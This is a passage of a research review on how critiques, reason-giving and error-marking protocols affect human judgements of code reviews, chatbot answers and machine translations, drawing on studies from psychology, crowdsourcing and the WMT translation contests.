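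At OpenAI, developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. For an earlier tool, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers closed 26.2% of the comments without acting on them, and one developer said that some of the mistakes it found "are not mistakes at all". Neither figure measures accuracy, because a developer may ignore a correct comment that is trivial, or follow a wrong one because that is quicker than disputing it. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer code changes now need a later bug fix, which is better evidence, though other things may have changed at the company over that period.

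Over-reliance is a concern in both sources. A developer may conclude from a clean review that the code is fine, even though the reviewer could have missed a problem or left out one it was unsure of.

### How a critique sways its reader

A critique can mislead people even on subjects they know well. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. They had GPT-4o write separate arguments for and against the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. People read one or both arguments about an answer, then rated how plausible it was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

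One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o objected that in many households the bedroom is a communal space, and that the person might not own a radio.

The table shows the average ratings, with the gap between right and wrong answers.

| Arguments shown | Social: right | Social: wrong | Gap | General: right | General: wrong | Gap |
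|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Arguments against the right answers lowered their ratings by more than a point, and arguments for the wrong answers raised theirs by almost half a point. The gap between right and wrong answers matters most for preference data, because the ratings are supposed to separate good answers from bad ones. When every answer came with a critique, the gap halved for social questions and shrank by about a third for general ones, though people still rated the right answers higher on average. Showing people arguments on both sides didn't restore the gap.

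Right answers got lower ratings even when people read arguments in favour of them. Palta and colleagues suggest that people who read a defence of something obvious start to wonder why it needs defending. The drop may instead reflect differences between groups of raters, since the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. That can't explain the whole pattern, because ratings also differed widely among the three groups that read arguments. Right answers to the social questions, for example, averaged 3.84 with an argument in favour and 2.72 with one against.

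The experiment probably overstates the danger from an ordinary critic, because GPT-4o had instructions to argue against every answer, including the correct ones. A good critic would find little to say about those. The results apply better to a critic told to find fault regardless. A researcher who asks people "What is wrong with this answer?" gives them much the same instruction, so their replies may include unfounded objections to correct answers.

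### Showing critiques without causing over-reliance

Arguments on both sides may be more useful when people already lean towards one answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people difficult questions outside their expertise and told them that an AI model was usually but not always right. In one study, some of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall. The opposing argument gave people a reason to question an answer they would otherwise have trusted, whereas most people in the common-sense study needed no help.

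Letting people check answers themselves didn't reliably solve the problem. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Critiques may be more helpful if they leave out the verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check facts in AI answers with the help of an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too heavily when it displayed its explanation, label and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when it displayed only search results and evidence. This suggests showing the reader the disputed line and the relevant page of the manual, and letting her decide whether there is a fault.

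A critique also affects where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written this last kind of review themselves and presented it as AI-generated.

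| Starting point | Planted faults found (median) | Average time | Lines that reviewers commented on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 42 minutes | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 minutes | 371 |
| Complete review | 100% | 57 minutes | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted faults on average. If the developers had also found half of the remaining faults, the same share they found when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. The faults that GPT-4 missed may have been harder than average, but the developers' comments also clustered on the lines that GPT-4 had pointed to. They kept 89% of its points on average and ended up with longer reviews, though most of their additions were minor.

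Giving developers a review didn't save them time, even when it was complete and correct, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and with 24 reviews per group the study could easily have missed a moderate saving. Developers' confidence in their own reviews hardly changed either.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before they see the model's. This doesn't save time, but the person and the model can find different faults. It also gives anyone collecting preference data a record of what the person thought before the critique could influence her.

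## Experiments on how giving reasons changes a judgement

A developer who finishes her own review before reading the model's prevents the model from influencing her, but writing the review may influence her too. She has to put an answer's faults into words, which is easier for some faults, such as excessive length, than for others, such as a slightly condescending tone. If she then gives more weight to the faults that are easier to describe, writing the review has changed her judgement.

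Psychologists have reported this effect in ratings of jam and choices of posters. But other researchers have found that estimates improve when people think of reasons they might be wrong, and that paid workers judge web pages more reliably when they have to justify their judgements.

### Jam, courses and posters

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. After tasting them, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others explained how they had chosen their university subject. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the ratings of students who hadn't analysed the jams correlated with the experts' at 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was only 0.11 for those who had given reasons.

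In a second experiment, 243 students considered which courses to take. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. In Wilson and Schooler's explanation, giving reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, whereas evaluating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. Rubrics could also make options seem more alike, because they similarly ask people to evaluate many attributes.

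Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for taste, since nobody is wrong to enjoy a jam that experts dislike. For this reason, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) tested whether people who give reasons end up less happy with what they choose, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*.

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters. The experimenter unexpectedly offered them one to take home and left the room while they chose. Another experimenter phoned them an average of 25 days later and asked whether they still had the poster, whether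 they had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for.

| | No reasons | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the art posters (1 to 9) | 7.05 | 6.05 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.88 | 5.46 |
| Women who chose an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Later satisfaction (average standard score) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Giving reasons shrank the rating gap between the two kinds of poster from 3.2 points to 0.6. The share choosing an art poster was 32 percentage points lower among women who gave reasons, although the sample was so small that the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 to 53 points. Women who gave reasons were also significantly less satisfied with their posters later (p = 0.02). This difference seems to have developed after they went home, because they had initially rated their chosen posters at least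 as highly as the other women had rated theirs.

Wilson and colleagues think the reasons faded from memory and the women went back to judging posters as they usually did. If so, women who gave reasons but still chose a painting should have been as satisfied as the other women who chose one. Their average satisfaction score was −0.10, against 0.23 for the others. That difference may be due to chance, since the groups contained only 14 and 19 women. Giving reasons may also lower satisfaction in some other way, perhaps by drawing attention to flaws that people then keep noticing.

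The women's notes suggest how giving reasons shifted their ratings. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although women who gave no reasons mostly disliked these posters. For each painting, they gave 1.59 reasons for liking it and 1.20 for disliking it. It is probably easier to explain why a poster of a cat with a caption is funny than why a Monet is beautiful. An assistant scored how favourable each woman's reasons were, and these scores correlated at 0.93 with the women's own ratings.

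The dislikes suggest that preference data built from complaints alone could be misleading. The paintings attracted slightly more complaints than the humorous posters, so ranking by number of complaints would have put the humorous posters above the paintings. Wilson and colleagues did not test this difference, and it may be due to chance.

They asked for likes as well as dislikes. People who are told to look only for faults may find more of them and lower their ratings further, but this is conjecture. Psychologists have tested a related theory about choices, that people deciding which option to reject pay more attention to faults than people deciding which to accept. A close replication with 1,026 people found no consistent support for it, though the replication has critics.

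### How well the findings hold up

The MIT Press Reader offers two other explanations for the jam result. The students may have adjusted their ratings to match their reasons because they thought the researchers would compare the two. Most of them also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have forgotten or mixed up the flavours and relied on whatever was easy to describe. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but that is too few students to settle the matter.

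Neither explanation fits the poster study well. The posters were in front of the women as they wrote. The experimenter had told them they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, and she threw the sheets away before they rated anything. They also chose their posters in private, so they had little reason to choose one just to look consistent.

Neither study seems to have been directly replicated, which is a problem because both were small. Research on a related idea, that people choose better after a distraction than after deliberation, also began with striking results. In one early study, 60% of distracted people chose the best of four fictional cars, compared with 25% of those who had thought about the choice. *On making the right choice* then tested the idea with 399 people and found no benefit from distraction. Its review of earlier studies found a benefit only in the small ones. These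 studies didn't test whether giving reasons changes a judgement, but their results are a good reason to want a larger poster study.

Repetition doesn't seem to remove the effect. Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which people analysed their reasons on four separate occasions, and their attitudes changed about as much as after one. An annotator who writes critiques every day may therefore still be affected.

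### Assuming that the first estimate is wrong

In 2009 Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig proposed dialectical bootstrapping, a method that uses self-criticism to improve estimates. A person makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and considers whether those reasons suggest it is too high or too low. She then makes a second estimate, and the researcher averages the two. When they tested this on the dates of historical events, averaging improved accuracy more if people had questioned their first answer than if they had simply answered twice.

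Averaging two estimates can improve on the first even when the second is worse. Suppose someone guesses that the jar of 568 jelly beans holds 450, then considers that small beans pack closely together and guesses 700. Her first guess is off by 118 and her second by 132, but their average, 575, is off by only 7. Any second guess between 450 and 922 would have brought the average closer to the truth than her first guess. In general, if the second estimate misses on the other side, the average is closer than the first estimate as long as the second error is less than three times the first.

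A second guess that repeats the mistakes of the first adds little. If both estimates have error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging two estimates reduces the variance by only 5% if their correlation is 0.9, but by 25% if it is 0.5. Thinking of reasons the first estimate might be wrong should lower the correlation by bringing different considerations into the second. But averaging the two, like averaging across a crowd, can't remove a bias that the estimates share.

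In *Adaptive Information Search and Judgment Strategies in Solitary and Competitive Tasks*, a dissertation that Herzog and Hertwig supervised, Phillips (2014) applied the method to other problems. In one set, people combined pieces of evidence into a probability. The instructions led them to change their strategy, and averaging their flawed answers gave a result closer to the correct answer. In another task, people could beat the simple average by taking into account how confident they were in each estimate, and the instructions increased this advantage.

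Dialectical bootstrapping averages the judgement people made before thinking of reasons with the one they made afterwards. The jam tasters rated each jam only once, after writing their reasons, so the reasons could replace what they had thought while tasting. A researcher could collect a rating, then a critique, then a second rating, and average the two ratings. We don't know whether this would help with matters of taste, because the method relies on errors that fall on opposite sides of a true value.

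### Having to justify a relevance judgement

Search companies and researchers pay people to judge whether web pages are relevant to a query. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) required workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to justify each rating with a short passage copied from the page.

In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 10,000 judgements and found that requiring workers to copy a supporting passage from the page made their judgements more reliable. The requirement added almost no time for workers with experience of the task. This is very different from the earlier finding that annotators need about three times as long to write feedback as to state a preference. One likely explanation is that copying a sentence is quicker than composing one. The workers also had to read the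 page anyway, and may have noticed a suitable passage as they did. But only experienced workers were this quick, so collecting reasons would take longer in a campaign where most people do a few items and leave.

The requirement could have improved the judgements in several ways. Workers may have read more carefully because they needed a passage, or changed their minds when they couldn't find one. Careless workers may have put in more effort, or left, because a bad excerpt is easy to spot. Only a change of mind would resemble what happened with the jams and posters. To separate these effects, a researcher could tell some workers that nobody will read their excerpts, as Wilson and colleagues in effect told the women with the posters. If the improvement then disappeared, it probably came from the threat of being checked.

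Even so, catching careless work is useful, and a copied passage gives the researcher something to check, unlike a bare "more" or "less". Kutlu and colleagues point out that requesters usually protect themselves by collecting several judgements of each item, which raises costs and may lower what each worker earns. If reasons made single judgements more trustworthy, requesters could collect fewer. Reasons can also help explain disagreements. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) used them to study why crowd workers and experts judge the same pages differently.

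### What could explain the different results

Giving reasons may help when a question has a right answer and do harm when it is a matter of taste. That would fit the experiments on historical dates, web pages and posters. But this is a conjecture, because the experiments differ in many other ways and none varied whether a right answer existed. It also fits the jam and course studies poorly, because they compared judgements with a standard, and giving reasons moved people away from it.

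It may matter more whether people can name the qualities that a good judgement depends on. A page's relevance depends largely on what it says, so a worker can copy out the evidence. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, which people like for a few obvious reasons. The flavour of a jam is much harder to describe. The notes on the posters somewhat support this explanation, because the reasons that came to the women's minds did not match how other women felt about the same posters. However, Wilson and colleagues did not record what the women who wrote the notes had thought beforehand. A better test would give the same people some items that are easy to describe and some that are hard.

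For chatbot answers, this would mean that asking for reasons is safer for some faults than for others. An annotator can point to a wrong date or a missing step, but if she has to explain why one poem is better than another, she may talk herself into preferring the one with the tidier rhymes.

Expertise has more direct support. Wilson and colleagues divided the women by how many art courses they had taken.

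| | Few art courses: no reasons | Few art courses: reasons | More art courses: no reasons | More art courses: reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the art posters | 7.39 | 5.56 | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| Rating of the humorous posters | 3.63 | 6.08 | 4.17 | 4.97 |
| Later satisfaction | 0.21 | −0.54 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Giving reasons reversed the order of the two kinds of poster among women with little training in art, but made little difference among the others. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant for either the ratings (p = 0.10) or satisfaction (p = 0.14), partly because the researchers had data on art courses for only 35 women. But Wilson and colleagues describe an earlier study of political attitudes that found the same pattern, in which only people who knew little about politics changed their attitudes after giving reasons. The proposed explanation is that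 an expert's beliefs about a subject mostly support the same judgement, so it matters less which of them come to mind.

The order of the reason and the judgement may matter as well. In the jam and poster studies, people gave reasons first, and the reasons seem to have shaped the ratings. Reasons given after a rating is recorded can't change that rating. In a long annotation job, though, annotators know after the first item that they will have to explain themselves, and may choose whichever answer is easier to defend. None of these experiments compared the two orders, so the advantage of rating first is plausible but untested here. Some annotation campaigns deliberately have people mark errors before they give a score.

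Reasons given after a judgement have a different weakness, because they may not be the real ones. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), supermarket shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose the one they preferred. The researchers secretly swapped the contents of the containers, then asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In the rest, they explained a preference for the product they had just turned down. So asking people to rate first may protect the rating but produce a critique that doesn't give the real reasons for it.

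### How annotators read chatbot answers

Annotators who compare chatbot answers sometimes have to give a reason too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 people read the answers before choosing. The study blurred the text except around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed what each person was reading. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs and then picked a reason from a list, such as "more helpful" or "more concise".

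People reread something in 54% of cases. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases and the one they rejected in 25.4%. They also skipped more of the rejected answer, and in both answers they were most likely to skip words near the end. A written critique of a rejected answer may therefore describe only its opening. Asking people to copy out evidence of a fault, as the relevance workers did for their ratings, might make them read further.

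Agreement between annotators was fairly low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect) of 0.25. Annotators who agreed were more likely to have reread something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. Rereading may improve judgements, or careful people may reread more. Going back and forth probably means the pair was hard to judge.

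The link between the chosen reason and agreement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Even a stronger link would be weak evidence about the effect of giving reasons, because everyone gave one, and only after choosing. Measuring that effect would have required a comparison group that chose without giving a reason.

### Preferences that people form while answering

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no settled preference that giving reasons could distort. Some have no view but answer because they have to. Others construct a preference from whatever seems important at that moment.

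Their examples come from people who scored the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest the answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator has in mind. Asking that annotator for faults might well have made her more likely to see it as evasive. But a written reason, unlike the scores, would also have shown which view she took each time.

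It is harder to say how common such reversals are. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 281 cases in which the same person had rated how harmful two similarly worded requests were. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 15 points or less in 70.8%. These cases came from only three pairs of requests, and a single researcher had judged the requests in each pair equivalent.

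The paper reports as its main figure that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed analysis, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict. Compared with draws from the whole group, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Out of the 150 prompts in the dataset, PluriHarms, 17 changes would be about 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the main figure may combine both comparisons. If it does, it overstates the effect of removing inconsistent annotators.

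The filter measures how much an annotator's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, compared with how much her ratings vary in general. It doesn't measure whether she contradicts herself about the same prompt. Prompts about privacy can range from mild to alarming, and an annotator who notices the difference may look less consistent than one who rates them all at 90. Less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and some of them may have been better at recognising mild prompts.

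Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persists among annotators who pass attention checks. They also argue that a large dataset won't average out errors that lean in one direction, as the lower harm ratings suggest these do. They accept that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting annotators in this way produces a better reward model.

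They advise having annotators judge 5% to 8% of items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. To test the effect of giving reasons, a researcher could also randomly assign annotators to give their reasons before the score, after it or not at all, and see which group's scores on the repeated items change least. Stable scores wouldn't prove that the reasons had helped, however, because someone who thinks of the same easily worded complaint twice will probably give the same score twice. For matters of taste, it would also be worth phoning people a few weeks later, as Wilson and colleagues did, to ask whether they still like what they chose.

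## Annotation campaigns that mark errors before scoring

Machine translation researchers have tried ratings, comparisons and error marking on a large scale at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual contest in which systems translate the same texts and people judge the results. In 2006 the judges scored translations for accuracy and fluency. From 2008 they ranked competing translations, and from 2017 they gave each one a score from 0 to 100. In the latest contests, most judges have marked a translation's errors before scoring it.

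### Three ways to judge one sentence

The annotator tutorial in Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues' *Error Span Annotation* (2024) includes "The dog stayed inside" as one of the faulty translations of the German sentence "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" ("The dog ran outside"). An annotator could judge this translation under any of three protocols.

| Protocol | What the annotator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
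| Direct assessment | Gives a score from 0 to 100 | Perhaps 20 |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Highlights "stayed inside", calls it a major error and picks a category, such as mistranslation | −5 |
| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | Highlights "stayed inside", calls it a major error, then gives a score from 0 to 100 | 20, the tutorial's suggestion |

The MQM score comes from a formula:

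$$\text{score} = -5 \times \text{major errors} - 1 \times \text{minor errors}$$

Minor errors are matters of style, grammar or word choice, while major errors seriously change the meaning or make the text hard to read. "The dog walked outside" has one minor error, so its MQM score is −1, and the tutorial suggests an ESA score of 80. If a translation leaves out the dog, the annotator marks a "missing" tag at the end of the text. The tutorial suggests an ESA score of 5 for this translation, but the MQM formula gives −5, the same score as for a translation that says the dog stayed inside.

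The formula also penalises long texts. A paragraph with two major errors scores −10, and the same paragraph printed twice would score −20. A single mistake can also count twice. One system translated "entered" in "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data, which made both the main verb and its auxiliary wrong, so the annotator marked two errors.

For a contest between automatic error-finders, WMT (2026) uses a formula that starts at 100 and subtracts 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. "The dog stayed inside" would score 90, even though it gets the only important fact wrong.

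MQM annotators need training in the error categories, and Kocmi and colleagues paid them double. Any competent bilingual person can give a direct score, but direct scores vary so much that a contest needs more of them.

### Putting 13 translations in order

Kocmi and colleagues compared the protocols on 207 English segments, each with 13 German translations, 12 by machines and one by a human. Eight bilingual annotators used ESA, ten translators repeated the ESA round, and ten specialists used MQM. WMT had already collected direct scores and MQM marks for these translations in 2023, and the researchers used WMT's MQM scores as the reference.

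Thirteen translations form 78 pairs, and ESA and the repeated MQM round each put 74 of them (94.9%) in the same order as the reference. Direct assessment did clearly worse. Scores computed from the ESA marks with the MQM formula also did worse than the scores the same annotators gave after marking.

This comparison favours ESA over direct assessment because the reference is also an error-marking protocol. If annotators looking for errors tend to overlook something, such as a dull style, neither ESA nor the reference will record it. Kocmi and colleagues also checked, without the reference, how few segments each protocol needed to reach its own final order. ESA needed the fewest, but they could not fairly include direct assessment because different people had given those scores in a different campaign.

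They also fault direct assessment for putting the human translation in the second group, whereas the reference put it first. This assumes that a human translation should rank first. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs.

ESA's advantage is much smaller for individual segments. In the 2024 study, the two ESA groups had rank correlations of 0.227 and 0.250 with the reference. Direct assessment, at 0.209, matched the reference slightly better than a second round of MQM, the reference's own protocol, at 0.189. A contest can average scores over hundreds of segments, but a reward model learns from individual answers, so ESA would probably improve its training data less than it improves the ranking of whole systems.

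### Why the marks need a score

The groups differed greatly in how many errors they marked, even when they used the same protocol on the same translations.

| | ESA, first group | ESA, second group | MQM, repeated | MQM, WMT's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.37 |
| Score from the MQM formula | −1.1 | −2.2 | −1.2 | −7.1 |
| Score given after marking | 81.8 | 84.5 | none | none |

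The second ESA group marked more than twice as many errors as the first, yet gave slightly higher scores. WMT's MQM annotators marked more than six times as many as the specialists who repeated the task. Error counts therefore depend heavily on the annotators. They can still be used to rank systems if the same people judge all of them, but a researcher who gave each system to a different group could easily conclude that a system translated badly when its annotators were only stricter.

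Annotators also notice errors they don't mark. Kocmi and colleagues spoiled some translations by replacing a few words with random ones, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA annotators highlighted the nonsense only 56% of the time, but gave the spoiled version a lower score 86% of the time. MQM annotators, whose scores depend entirely on their marks, highlighted it 76% of the time and gave the spoiled version a lower score 78% of the time.

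The formula's weights don't seem to be the problem. Kocmi and colleagues looked for the weights that best reproduced the annotators' own scores and found that a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one, almost exactly MQM's ratio. The annotators' scores probably do better than the formula because annotators can account for faults they didn't mark and can penalise one major error far more than another.

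### Agreement, time and cost

The two ESA groups' scores for the same segments correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.28 for the two MQM rounds. The MQM rounds also used different software and showed the translations in a different order, which may have lowered their agreement. Even 0.48 is modest, because one group's scores account for less than a quarter of the variation in the other's.

Kocmi and colleagues had annotators repeat the task two months later. The ESA annotators' new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.40, against 0.19 under MQM. But MQM did better on a measure that uses only the order of the scores, at 0.21 against 0.15. The specialists' marks were even less stable, as they marked overlapping text again only 29% of the time.

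A typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM, a saving that Kocmi and colleagues put at 32%. Pooling all the annotations gives 29 and 38 seconds, a saving of 23%. Since the MQM specialists earned double, ESA cost a little over a third as much per segment. Different people used the two protocols, so some of the difference in speed may be due to the annotators.

The researchers did not repeat direct assessment and had no timings from WMT, so there are no comparable figures for its agreement or annotation time. They assume it is faster than ESA, which is almost certainly right, since ESA asks for the same score plus the marks. But we don't know whether ESA is better than direct assessment for the same annotation time. If marking doubles the time, a fair test would compare one ESA score with the average of two direct scores.

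### Revising earlier marks

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested another way to use the extra time in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025). Professional translators marked errors in news translations, then revised marks that they, a colleague or an AI system had made. They could delete, change or add marks, and did not know whose work they were revising. The table gives the results for Chinese–English and English–German as percentages of the marks present before revision.

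| Whose marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 81%, 83% | 8%, 6% | 11%, 10% | 30%, 41% |
| A colleague's | 62%, 67% | 13%, 12% | 25%, 21% | 59%, 55% |
| An AI system's | 48%, 48% | 23%, 28% | 29%, 25% | 174%, 202% |

The most surprising figures are in the first row. Professionals who reviewed their own annotations kept most of their error marks and added about a third more, so a single pass misses many errors.

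Separate annotators also agreed more often after revision. For English–German, they agreed on which of two translations was better, or that the two were equal, about 57% of the time after one pass and 65% after revision. For Chinese–English, agreement rose from about 53% to 57%. But revision needs a second pass, and Riley and colleagues did not compare it with averaging two independent sets of marks. When Wen and colleagues made a similar comparison for critiques of exam answers, most of the advantage of the extra layer disappeared.

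People who revise marks may also trust them too much. To test this, the researchers highlighted random words that no annotator had marked and labelled them as major errors. The translators left 13% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A few people accounted for many of the unchanged marks, including one who kept 79%. A campaign could use false marks to find such annotators before the real work starts.

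Translators took 12% less time in Chinese–English and 2% less in English–German when they started from an AI system's marks instead of from nothing. In almost every comparison, their marks were also closer to the revised human ones. This is a better result than the developers got from GPT-4's code reviews, perhaps because the translators kept looking for errors and added about two marks for each one they received.

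AI systems have since improved. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents an automatic evaluator that finds errors as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. However, human marks are not very consistent themselves. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human marks on the same translations overlapped with a score of 0.51, where 1 would mean identical marks. The four AI models tested scored between 0.39 and 0.44 against the human marks.

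### The 2025 and 2026 contests

In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two. Agreement between ESA annotators ranged from 0.17 to 0.96, and Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the annotators' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted it. Their tables suggest that the range of translation quality did predict it. These are some of the results for translations from English.

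| Target language | Highest and lowest average score | Correlation between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 and 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 and 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Russian | 83.4 and 56.2 | 0.36 |
| Chinese | 88.4 and 70.5 | 0.23 |
| Maasai | 9.8 and 0.5 | 0.17 |

Annotators agreed more when the gap between the best and worst systems' average scores was larger (a correlation of about 0.82 across the 12 language pairs with an agreement figure). For example, many systems wrote Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and annotators easily agreed that this was bad. Agreement was low where the translations were all fairly good, as in Chinese, or all useless, as in Maasai. The agreement of 0.96 for Arabic therefore doesn't show that the Arabic annotators were more careful than the Chinese ones.

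A translation researcher who rechecked the Serbian results found that the annotators had missed non-existent words and marked correct passages as errors. In some segments, they had marked every word only because the system used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and had then given those segments scores ranging from 10 to 90.

The same researcher went through 40 documents again and marked especially natural, idiomatic passages as well as errors. A middle-ranked system called GemTrans had the largest share of these passages, at 5.7% of its words, compared with about 4.2% for the human translation. It also had errors in 9.6% of its words, and annotators who mark only errors would record only that figure. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that not recording strengths also affected the fiction translations, which got the highest scores of any type of text, because an annotator looking for errors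 may reward prose that is correct but lifeless. One researcher's opinion of 40 documents is weak evidence, but asking annotators to mark strengths as well would be easy to test.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have annotators judge several translations side by side, marking the errors in each and then scoring each one. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this protocol, called contrastive ESA, in *Contrastive ESA*, with professional translators on ten Japanese translations of 97 English segments.

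| Translations on screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Average gap between two annotators' scores | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Average gap between one annotator's repeated scores | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Errors marked per segment | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which took 31% less time than showing one and gave the smallest gap between annotators. Showing four did no better than showing two on that measure, so the advantage of three may be partly due to chance. The researchers expected that finding an error in one translation would help annotators find it in the others, but annotators marked fewer errors when they saw more than one translation. This accounts for much of the time saved, because the time per marked error fell by only 13%. Annotators may have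 marked fewer trivial errors or missed more errors.

Side-by-side judging could also unfairly lower the score of a decent translation that appears next to an excellent one. Zouhar and colleagues found this effect, but it was only about half a point out of 100.

*In the Blind* (2026) reports 561,481 errors marked in 102,060 judged items from the 2026 contest, and shows that the ranking still depends on how a researcher averages the scores. One set of translations came 13th out of 44 when every segment counted equally, and 20th when every document did. Machine translations that people had corrected rose from eighth to second with the same change. Each spoken recording was a document of one segment, so recordings made up 20% of the segments in the first set but 66% of the documents.

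### Factual errors in chatbot answers

Unlike a translator, who has the original text, someone reading a chatbot's answer often has nothing to check it against. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how this affects both overall scores and error labels in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained, such as repetition, irrelevance or a false statement.

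The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the first group's scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request had much less effect, which suggests that training a model on overall scores would do little to reduce these errors.

This result may mean that people don't care much about factual errors, or that they don't notice them. The second group's labels can't settle which, because they were unreliable too. Agreement was lowest for factual errors, at 0.64 on a chance-corrected measure, compared with 0.94 for refusals. If the labels miss many factual errors, the estimate of their effect on the scores will be too small.

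General dislike of an answer also affected the labels. The researchers sometimes showed annotators an answer that the model had written to a different question. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet annotators reported more factual errors and contradictions in them.

The study also comes close to testing the main idea behind ESA, because the people who checked for errors gave an overall score as well. Their scores followed the error labels more closely than the first group's did for almost every kind of error. Checking for errors therefore seems to change the score that follows, although the match may be closer partly because the same people gave both. The two groups also ranked the top two models differently. The first group scored Falcon 40B above MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76, while the error-checkers scored MPT higher, by 3.77 to 3.66, but these gaps are small enough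 to be due to chance. The error-checkers had reported more errors in Falcon's answers for eight of the ten kinds, though not for factual errors.

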